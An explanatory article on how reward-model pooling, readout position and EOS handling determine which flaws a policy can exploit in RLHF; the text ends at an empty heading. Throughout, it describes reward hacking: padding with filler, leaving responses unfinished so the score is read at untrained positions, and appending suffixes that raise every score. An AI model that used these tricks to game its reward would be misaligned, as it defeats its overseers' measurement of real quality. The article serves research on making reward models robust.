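# How reward model architecture and pooling choices shape what gets exploited

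## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is trained to score responses. Its scores are used to train another language model, called the policy, or to select among the policy's responses. Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique best known from ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more text than human annotators could read.

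The score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Some bad responses score well, and a policy trained to raise its score tends to learn to produce them. Which bad responses score well depends on the preference data, the base model (the language model from which the reward model started), and the readout. The readout is how the model's internal vectors become a score: which position supplies the vector, how several vectors are combined into one, and what formula turns the result into a number.

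### From text to a number

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, shows three answers about Schrödinger's cat with the scores that one public reward model gave them. The correct answer describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. One wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". The other repeats that mistake and adds a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is.

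A reward model takes the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions. Most reward models start from decoder-only Transformers, whose attention is causal, meaning that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The output at each position is a vector called a hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives its length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

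With causal attention, each position's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Given the same prompt, the hidden states for the correct answer and its one-word variant can therefore differ only from "superposition" or "entanglement" onward. Only the last position's hidden state can depend on the whole response.

So the usual design takes its vector from there. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share the survey's title, gives sample code for the standard model. The code finds the last token that is not padding, normally the EOS token that marks the end of the response, and drops every other hidden state. This is the simplest form of pooling, the rule that reduces many hidden states to one vector; other rules average or weight all the positions. A scalar head, usually a single linear layer, then produces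 the score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token, $w$ a vector of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. The model uses billions of parameters to compute $h_{\text{last}}$, but the score depends on $h_{\text{last}}$ only through one weighted sum of its entries.

### Learning from pairs

Nobody knows the "true" score of an answer about Schrödinger's cat, so there is no target number to train on. Annotators supply comparisons instead. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links the two by treating the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

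$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. A reward model with a scalar head and this loss is a Bradley-Terry reward model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. The constant $b$ therefore cancels, and a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself.

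In the RM-Bench example, the correct answer scored 4.48 and the variant with one word changed scored 4.47. The difference of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.5025 that the correct answer is better and a loss of 0.688, close to the 0.693 that a probability of 0.5 would give. The longer wrong answer scored 4.66, so the difference is −0.18, the probability falls to 0.455 and the loss rises to 0.787. If the correct answer had led by 3 points, the loss would have been 0.049.

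The slope of the loss has size $1-\sigma$ of the score difference, which is roughly 0.50 and 0.54 for the two real pairs and 0.05 for the imaginary one. Training therefore adjusts the model strongly for pairs it misranks or cannot tell apart, and hardly at all once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses can lower the loss, so if annotators mostly chose longer responses, a weight on length lowers it just as a weight on accuracy would.

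Liu and colleagues attribute the 4.66 to length. They may be right, but the example alone can't establish it, because the added clause brings new content as well as new tokens. The two wrong answers are identical up to that clause, so in a standard last-token model their hidden states are too. The extra 0.19 must come from the clause and from taking the vector at a later position.

### Generative verifiers and process reward models

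A generative verifier is a language model that judges a response by producing text or a verdict token, which is then used to determine the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model is asked whether the response is good and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". This requires no new scalar head, since a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. In other versions, the model writes an assessment and a program extracts the verdict from the text. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the model to write a short explanation, followed by a letter in brackets that indicates which of two assistants did better or that they tied.

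A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. According to Lambert, a PRM traditionally makes a prediction only where a step ends, for instance at a double line break, and classifies the step as correct, neutral or incorrect. An aggregation rule then combines the step scores into one reward, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the scores themselves. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the reward is 0.67 using the mean, 0.2 using the minimum and 0.9 using the last score.

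### What optimisation does to the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used to update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats, often for thousands of batches.

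To stop the policy from drifting too far, most RLHF systems keep a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge a penalty for departing from it. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

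In the cat example, the longer wrong answer scores 0.18 higher than the correct one. By that formula, optimisation with $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by $e^{1.8}$, about 6. With $\tau = 0.05$, the factor is about 37. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the policy still moves toward the answer the reward model scores higher.

The policy ends up producing text unlike the training pairs because each score is true quality plus an error, so selecting on the score means selecting partly on the error. Suppose all of a policy's responses to some prompt are equally good, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random response has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring of 10 has an average error of 1.54, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an average error of 2.51. The survey by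 Liu and colleagues also warns that drawing more samples in best-of-n makes it easier to hit on a response that exploits the model's errors.

Reinforcement learning compounds this because each new batch of responses comes from a policy that has already moved towards the responses that scored highest before. After enough rounds, the policy can produce text that was rare or absent in the preference data, so annotators' choices did little or nothing to correct its score. Such text is called out-of-distribution because it is unlike the inputs the reward model was trained on.

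Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses a similar definition from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who described gaming the flaws of a reward model. Reward hacking can involve ordinary responses, such as the answer that scored 4.66, as well as out-of-distribution inputs.

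### What the benchmarks measure

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct responses regardless of their style. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. For chat, maths and code, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. Every response comes in concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions. "Hard accuracy" is the share of comparisons ranked correctly when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The top model of 2024 correctly ranked 89.0% of the easy comparisons, where the right response has the more elaborate style, and 46.6% of the hard ones, slightly worse than guessing.

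*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models used as judges on 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. At the time, GPT-4o did barely better than guessing as a judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 judges with the reference labels of 17 public datasets. Agreement averaged 66.5%, but 11 of the datasets record preferences, where a judge can disagree with the label without being wrong.

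*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A PRM has to find that step or report that none exists. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) follows a common convention and takes the first step scoring below 0.5 as the model's answer. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts everything gets zero. Checking only the final answer would miss some of these errors. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and 51.8% did on the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH.

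All three benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which is different from resistance to optimisation. One reason is that the examples don't come from the policy in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on other outputs may be misleading. They also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, and a policy needs those gaps to learn.

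Optimisation pushes towards the highest score, so one reliable weakness in a reward model may be enough to exploit, even if the model does well on average. *HARVE* (2026) compared the scores that eight reward models with scalar heads gave to genuine and hacked responses. On average, the models scored the genuine response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but in one category a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 21%.

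A reward model's accuracy still gives some indication of how well policies trained on it will perform. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between reward models' benchmark results and the performance of policies trained on them, compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark, RewardBench. This is suggestive at best, since it rests on just four reward models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports evidence that a scorer's robustness during training matters more than its accuracy beforehand.

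The direct way to measure a reward model's resistance to hacking is to optimise a policy against it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained a small policy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, using process reward model (PRM) scores as the reward, and tracked both the average score and the share of correct answers. If the score rises but the answers don't improve, the policy is hacking the reward.

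### Telling architecture apart from data and size

In *HARVE*, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model on most categories, so size alone evidently doesn't protect a reward model from exploits. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the readout, because the two models have different developers, base models and training data.

A stricter test is to change only the readout, keeping the data and base model fixed. If the exploit changes, it is attributable to architecture. Razin and colleagues came close to this in a study of implicit reward models, which score a response by its log-probability. They trained these and ordinary scalar-head models on the same data, with the same loss, from the same six language models, and varied only how the reward was computed. The implicit reward models performed worse on paraphrased and translated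 responses, so the readout is the likely cause.

They also repeated every configuration with three random seeds. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently once inputs shift, so a single pair of training runs could differ by luck. Aggregation rules are easier to test, at least before any policy trains on them, because the mean and minimum can be computed from the same step scores without retraining. Changing the pooling or head normally requires a new training run, and the gradients passing back through the new readout change the hidden states too. The effect of those changes still counts as architectural, because the new readout caused them. An exploit that survives every change of readout more likely comes from the data or the base model.

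## Reading the score from the last token

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) also tries other pooling rules, but it reads the score from the last token for the usual reason that only this token can draw on the whole response. The Bradley-Terry loss for each preference pair then uses only the outputs at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, so training corrects only those two outputs.

The scalar head can still turn any hidden state into a number. Its output at response token $k$ is $r(x, y_{0..k})$, and its output at the last position $K$, $r(x, y_{0..K})$, is the score $r(x,y)$. The loss constrains only this last output, so the outputs at earlier tokens can be almost anything. Training does change the computation at earlier tokens, because the last position gathers information from them, but it makes them more useful to the last position rather than making their own outputs meaningful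 as scores.

### What the untrained positions produce

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how poorly reward models score responses before the final token. It tested seven models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the others on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All were trained on 90% of a public set of preference pairs and tested on the other 10%. The chosen response outscored the rejected one in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs at the final token, but in only 48.0% to 60.1% at the midpoint of each response. Guessing would give 50%.

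That could have an innocent explanation, since half a response may simply not contain enough to judge. To find out, Nikulkov trained a second set of models from the same checkpoints on the same pairs, but added two terms to the loss so that every position received training. The method is called temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). Its aim is for the output at each token to equal the final score one should expect, given the text so far:

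$$r(x,y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

The first added term, lookahead consistency, penalises the squared distance between each intermediate output and the final score:

$$L_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r(x,y_{0..k}) - \mathrm{SG}[r(x,y)]\big)^2$$

$\mathrm{SG}$ stands for stop-gradient, which means training treats the number inside the brackets as a constant, so the intermediate outputs move toward the final score without pulling it toward them. Squared error is the right penalty here because the average minimises it. If half of the responses with a certain opening end up scoring 4 and the other half −2, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 1, the expected final score.

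The second term, smoothness, compares each output with the next one:

$$L_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_{0..k-1}) - \mathrm{SG}[r(x,y_{0..k})]\big)^2$$

One token before the end, the target is the final score, so the best prediction is the expected final score. One token earlier, the target is that prediction, so the best prediction is again the expected final score. The same reasoning applies to each earlier token, back to the first. The full loss is $L_{\text{BT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{sm}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{LA}}$, with both added terms summed over the two responses.

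These terms have the same form as two standard losses for value functions. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, which for a language model is a partly written response. Apart from the KL penalty, all the reward in RLHF arrives at the last token, so fitting each intermediate output to the final score is Monte Carlo learning, and fitting it to the next estimate is temporal-difference learning. This explains the paper's title, though the title describes reward models with the added terms much better than ordinary ones.

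| Base model | Ordinary: final | Ordinary: midpoint | TCRM: final | TCRM: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

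At least for the larger models, the first half of a response contains most of the evidence needed to rank it. The 32B TCRM model ranked 88.9% of pairs correctly from half of each response. The ordinary model did worse because it wasn't trained to score responses at that point. Both models use the same base model, data and head, so the difference comes from the loss. The gain is much smaller for the 1.7B model, which may be too weak to predict a final score from half a response.

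On Llama 3.1 8B, each term helped on its own. Lookahead with a weight of 0.01 raised midpoint accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% without lowering final accuracy. Smoothness needed a weight of 3 to reach 82.1%, and final accuracy fell by about a point. A lookahead weight of 1 was too high and cut final accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy degrades faster without the stop-gradient, but in the published table it degrades less, to 83.8% at the same weight, so either the claim is wrong or someone swapped the table labels.

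Ordinary reward models can give informative scores to partial responses. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) used this in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* to reduce the compute that best-of-$n$ needs. They generated 1,000 responses to a request for help with stealing money from a bank account, and scored each one with an ordinary Mistral 7B reward model after 256 tokens and again at the end. A refusal scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, while a response that began to comply scored −1.88 and −0.50. Across the 1,000 responses, the two scores correlated substantially. In hindsight, stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the response with the highest final score.

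The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a response's first sentence usually shows whether it refuses, whereas preference pairs often differ in subtler ways. How the partial text is given to the model could matter too. A program that cuts a response at 256 tokens and appends an EOS token reads the score at the kind of position the loss trained, although the truncated response looks odd. Nikulkov read the output in the middle of the text, without an EOS token.

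The untrained outputs can matter a little during training, even if nobody uses them as rewards. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, needs a value function alongside the reward model, and many projects start it as a copy of the reward model. The value function then inherits the untrained outputs, and Nikulkov found that it took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. A TCRM model is useful as a value function from the first step. However, the resulting policies were equally good. An AI judge preferred the TCRM-trained policy on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary one on 34.3% (p = 0.85). On the rest, the result was a tie or depended on the order of presentation. Both policies got their reward from the final token, which is trained in both kinds of reward model. The comparison measured general quality and wasn't designed to detect reward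 hacking.

### Responses that never end

A policy can have its score read from an untrained position by not finishing its response. Training runs set a maximum response length, and a response cut off at that limit has no EOS token. The usual code then reads the score from whatever token came last before the cutoff.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) replicated an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they print the reward model's output at each token of one summary. The first six outputs lie between −4.5 and −7.0. The output is −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the EOS token. Because attention is causal, the output at the last word would be the same if the text had stopped there. Removing the question mark and EOS token would therefore have lowered the summary's score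 by about 2.5 points, probably more than most changes of wording would.

In every reward model and for every policy that Huang and colleagues examined, the outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative. An unfinished response would therefore usually have got a low score from these models, but only by luck, because nothing in the loss guarantees it. In Nikulkov's ordinary Llama model, the intermediate outputs differed from the final score by 3.7 points in root mean square, and a policy that explores enough cut-off points could find some where the error raises its score. Where a text stops can have a large effect. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the same gibberish averaged about +7 when cut at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at 2,048.

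Nikulkov found that the TCRM score often jumps at the EOS token, even though the model is trained at every position, and that the prediction error therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the end approaches. This is reasonable, because until the EOS token appears, a correction or a new mistake could still follow.

The common fix, called the "EOS trick", is to ignore the reward model in these cases and give any response without an EOS token a fixed low score. Huang and colleagues used −1. They suspect that the original OpenAI project did the same, since its published model always produced summaries that ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used −10 for responses that ran past 1,024 tokens. None of the four earlier open PPO implementations in its comparison used the trick.

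The trick gives every response a defined reward and teaches a rambling policy to emit the EOS token before the limit, which also holds down length. But the penalty doesn't depend on content. An excellent answer that needs 1,100 tokens gets the same −10 as 1,024 tokens of nonsense, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. If a task often needs more tokens than the limit allows, the easiest way to raise the reward is to write less, whether or not the shorter answer is better.

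The size of the penalty also matters. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point, so how harsh a score of −1 is depends on how the scores are shifted. Huang and colleagues shift them so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, which puts −1 one point below an average reference. Many finished summaries score lower than that. For one post, their largest reward model gave −1.66 to the reference summary and −3.42 to the summary by the policy's starting model. With a penalty of −1, a policy would have scored higher on that post by never finishing than by writing either of them. The trained policy found a summary scoring 2.87, so in this case finishing was still better than taking the penalty. A penalty of −10, which Ivison and colleagues use, leaves much less room for the problem, but they don't normalise their scores, so the margin depends on the reward model.

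A related mistake can stop the policy from learning to end its responses. Programs pad shorter sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, and many use the EOS token as padding. During the supervised training that precedes RLHF, these programs mask out the real EOS token along with the padding, so the model isn't trained to produce it. Huang and colleagues report that the model then often doesn't stop writing, and they recommend a separate padding token.

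Reusing the EOS token as the padding token can also change which position the score is read from. The code finds the first padding token and reads the score one position earlier. If padding and EOS are the same token, the code mistakes the real EOS for padding and reads the score from the last token before it. This is harmless if the reward model was trained with the same code, because it learned to produce the score at that position. If training and scoring use different conventions, the code reads an untrained output for every response, finished or not.

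The side on which sequences are padded has little effect on the score. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models with padding on the right, but generating text in batches requires padding on the left of the prompt, so the models scored sequences in a different layout during PPO. With the attention masks adjusted for the new layout, the average score of the 6.9-billion-parameter model changed by −0.0005, while the standard deviation across responses was about 1.9. Larger differences on individual responses could cancel out in that average, but there is no sign of a weakness that a policy could exploit.

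OpenAI may have stopped reading scores at the ordinary EOS token. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then at the company, described reading the score at a token reserved for the reward. Always appending such a token to the response would let a program read every score at a familiar token, though the response could still break off mid-sentence.

### Does the last token attract too much attention?

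Even reading the score from the right position may make the model neglect tokens far from it. Zang (2025) argues in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that scalar-head reward models concentrate on the later part of a sequence, which leaves their scores open to what the paper calls "attention hacking".

The evidence comes from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between two assistant replies in the same conversation. Zang joined each test prompt to its response, divided the sequence into ten equal stages and measured how much attention each stage received. Attention grew steadily from stage to stage in sequences the model judged correctly, but spiked in the late stages of those it misjudged. Zang then masked the stages one by one from the front. Accuracy stayed about the same until roughly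 80% of the sequence was masked, then dropped sharply.

Zang blames causal attention for the last token attending mostly to nearby tokens, on the grounds that it prevents the model from interacting with preceding tokens. But causal attention only blocks attention to later tokens, so the last token can attend to everything, including the first word of the prompt. Causal attention does prevent the prompt's hidden states from taking the response into account, so the model can't re-encode the question in light of the answer. That limitation doesn't by itself imply that the last token should attend mostly to nearby tokens.

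A simpler explanation for the masking result is that the prompt comes first and is the same for both responses, so it can favour one only through how well each response fits it. If a 300-token prompt is followed by a 75-token response, the response starts 80% of the way through, and masking the first eight stages removes the whole prompt and none of the response. Accuracy would then hold up until stage eight and fall afterwards in any model whose score depended mainly on the response, whichever position the score was read from. The experiment has no control for this. Masking equal shares of the prompt and the response separately would provide one, as would running the same test on a reward model with a different readout.

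If the prompts do take up most of those first eight stages, the model can apparently rank replies about as well without the question. This is another weakness, and it would benefit a policy that writes polished, generic answers. The preference data could cause it just as easily as the architecture could, for example if annotators mostly preferred the politer or more detailed reply whatever the question was.

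The late spikes in attention are harder to dismiss, but they are only correlated with errors. Pairs can be difficult because the two replies are nearly identical until the final sentence. Such pairs would draw attention to the end and also produce more errors, even if the attention did not cause them.

Zang's remedy, interaction distillation, trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a teacher model, DeBERTa. DeBERTa is a much smaller Transformer in which every token can attend to every other, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It reads the chosen and rejected sequences joined together and produces a map of how strongly each token attends to every other, both within a sequence and across the two. The reward model's top layer computes the same kind of map from its internal vectors, as if it had no causal restriction.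 A term added to the Bradley-Terry loss penalises the distance between the two maps. This makes training about 5% slower per batch. Scoring doesn't use the teacher, so the reward model works as before.

Zang trained policies with PPO against the distilled reward model and against an ordinary one, both built on Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. Excluding ties, the policy trained on the distilled model won 60.7% of comparisons on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summarisation. Ties were common. On helpfulness, the policy won 37% of all comparisons, tied 39% and lost 24%. The distilled reward model was also more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, by 5.8 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions but by only 0.4 on the helpfulness part of RMB.

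So distillation seems to work, but this doesn't confirm that causal attention and last-token scoring caused the problem. The distilled model still has both, so any improvement came without removing the supposed cause. The main experiments also don't repeat the masking test on the distilled model, which would have shown whether it relies less on the end of the sequence.

The ablations make the role of attention even less clear. When Zang used a DeBERTa teacher without the fine-tuning on sentence pairs, the win rate fell from 60.7% to 54.1% on helpfulness and from 65.6% to 61.3% on harmlessness, even though that teacher's attention also runs in both directions. What the teacher learned from the extra labelled data in fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 60% of the advantage over the 50% that equally good policies would get on helpfulness, and just over a quarter of it on harmlessness. However,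 dropping the within-sequence part of the imitation hurt more than dropping the part that compares the two sequences (win rates of 52.5% and 58.4% on helpfulness), as one would expect if the ordinary model did use its own sequence poorly.

### Changing only the ending

A more direct way to test whether endings have too much influence is to change only the ending of a response. Any difference in the score must then come from the new text and the new position of the readout, as with the two wrong answers about Schrödinger's cat.

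A change in score can be correct, though. Nikulkov used the 32-billion-parameter TCRM model to score several answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone scored highest. Adding "GA" lowered the score, and so did adding that Rome is known as the City of Love. Both drops are right, because "GA" turns the answer into a city in Georgia and the City of Love claim is false. Adding that Rome is known as the Eternal City, which is true, also lowered the score, though it partly recovered by the end of the phrase. A reader who wanted a short answer might also prefer "Rome" alone.

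TCRM's outputs are meaningful throughout a response, so we can follow the score token by token and see which words moved it. In another example, TCRM scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and recovered somewhat over the correct ones that followed. The ordinary model's outputs for the same list were too noisy to locate the error. Token-by-token scores help with diagnosis, but they don't show whether an ordinary model's final score overreacts to endings, because TCRM scored all the Rome answers.

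*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. It alters the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of each pair unchanged. Three only add something at the end: a random Twitter handle or web address, a repeated statement with no content, or, for programming questions, the code from the other response. The third is the most informative for a last-token model. Each program ends in a return statement, so the added code never runs, and the correct program stays correct even though its text now ends with the incorrect one.

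Accuracy fell substantially across the benchmark, and below chance under some of the harsher alterations. The drops were similar for seven reward models with scalar heads and three generative ones. The generative models see both responses inside a template and answer "A" or "B" after it, so they don't judge from the last token of either response. If brittleness came mainly from reading the score from that token, their accuracy should have dropped less. But most of the 28 alterations don't specifically target the ending, and the two groups also differ in training data and size, so the similar drops are weak evidence about suffixes.

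The benchmark can also miss the most exploitable kind of suffix, one that raises the score of every response. It usually alters both responses in a pair the same way and checks whether their ranking changes. A suffix that added five points to every response would not change the ranking, so the benchmark would not detect it, but a policy could gain five points on every prompt by using it. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy.

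Training can reduce the brittleness without changing the readout. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an added penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. Averaged over the alterations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat questions and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning questions, but accuracy on the original chat questions fell by about three points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later also compared training methods, using the benchmark to test Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

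To isolate the effect of the readout, researchers would need to train two reward models on the same pairs, starting from the same base model, with one reading the last token and the other averaging over all tokens. They could then add the same irrelevant sentence to the end of each response, and move it to the beginning to see how much its effect depends on position. They would compare raw changes in score, since the policy receives the raw score as its reward.

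## Averaging or weighting all tokens instead of reading one

Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens, so that the score doesn't depend on a single position:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry separately. Entry $j$ of the pooled vector is $\max_t h_{t,j}$, and different entries can come from different tokens. Attention pooling is a weighted average with learned weights:

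$$z_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t h_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} e^{a_i}}, \qquad a_t = u \cdot h_t$$

Here $u$ is a learned vector, and $a_t$ is called the logit of token $t$. The head then maps the pooled vector to a score as usual. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of pooling rules for decoder-only models, defines 19 of them, including averages over just the content words or just the named entities.

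With any of these rules, the training loss acts directly on hidden states throughout the response, whereas last-token pooling leaves the intermediate outputs untrained. But annotators still only choose between whole responses, so the data don't determine which tokens deserve the credit.

### What the formulas make cheap

Each formula implies some easy ways to raise a score. These are deductions, and how much each way matters in a trained model depends on what the model's hidden states contain.

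With a linear head, the mean-pooled score equals the average of the scores that the head would give to the tokens one by one:

$$w \cdot z_{\text{mean}} + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Suppose nine tokens of a response score +1 and one token, a serious mistake, scores −9. The average is 0. Adding $m$ filler tokens that each score +1 raises the average to $m/(m+10)$, so ten filler tokens raise it to 0.5 and ninety raise it to 0.9, even though the mistake is still there. A correct ten-token answer whose tokens all scored +0.4 would beat the original response but lose to the version with ten filler tokens.

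The gain has a ceiling, because filler can't raise the average above its own score, and filler that scores below the current average lowers it. A sum has no ceiling, since every filler token would add a full point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, consider alternatives to summing token rewards partly because of this bias towards length. One is a soft maximum, proportional to $\beta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\beta}$, where $r_t$ is the reward of token $t$ and $\beta$ is a temperature. If all $T$ tokens have the same reward $r$, this expression equals $r + \beta \log T$, which still grows with length, though slowly. Their soft minimum gives $r - \beta \log T$ in the same case, which favours short text.

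Filler also raises the mean less if a mistake lowers the scores of the tokens after it. With causal attention, the hidden states of those tokens can depend on the mistake, and training strongly favours using that dependence. Scoring two 300-token responses 3 points apart takes a 900-point difference at one token, or a 6-point difference at each of 150 tokens. A mistake near the end has few tokens after it, so mean pooling may penalise it too little.

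Max pooling has a different weakness. Appending text to a response doesn't change the earlier hidden states, so each entry of the pooled vector can only stay the same or rise. If an entry with a positive weight responds to citations, for example, one citation anywhere in the response earns the full credit. Mistakes can still reduce the score by raising an entry with a negative weight, but once one serious mistake has raised that entry, further mistakes that don't raise it higher add no further penalty.

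Attention pooling can let one token determine much of the score. In a 100-token response, if one token's logit is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ above the others, which are all equal, its weight is $99/(99+99)$, or one half. If that token scores +5 and the rest score −1, the response scores 2, compared with −0.94 under mean pooling. In a 1,000-token response, a token would need a logit advantage of about 6.9 to get half the weight, only 2.3 more. The policy could therefore raise its reward with any token that combines a high logit with a high score, however poor the rest of the response is.

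The same concentration can protect against filler. If the heavily weighted token is a mistake scoring −9 and the other 99 tokens score +1, the response scores −4. Doubling its length with filler tokens that score +1 and have ordinary logits raises the score only to about −2.3. Mean pooling would score the original response 0.9, even without filler.

Last-token pooling has some of these effects too, because attention inside the Transformer already mixes the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this mixing to spread the final reward over a response. The method takes the last layer's attention weights at the final position, averages them over the attention heads, and gives each token a proportional share of the reward. In the version that combines these shares with the usual reward at the end, the total stays the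 same, so a response that exploits the reward model gets as much reward as before. Spreading the reward this way affects how easily the policy learns, whereas changing the pooling rule changes the total reward.

### Which rule ranks responses best

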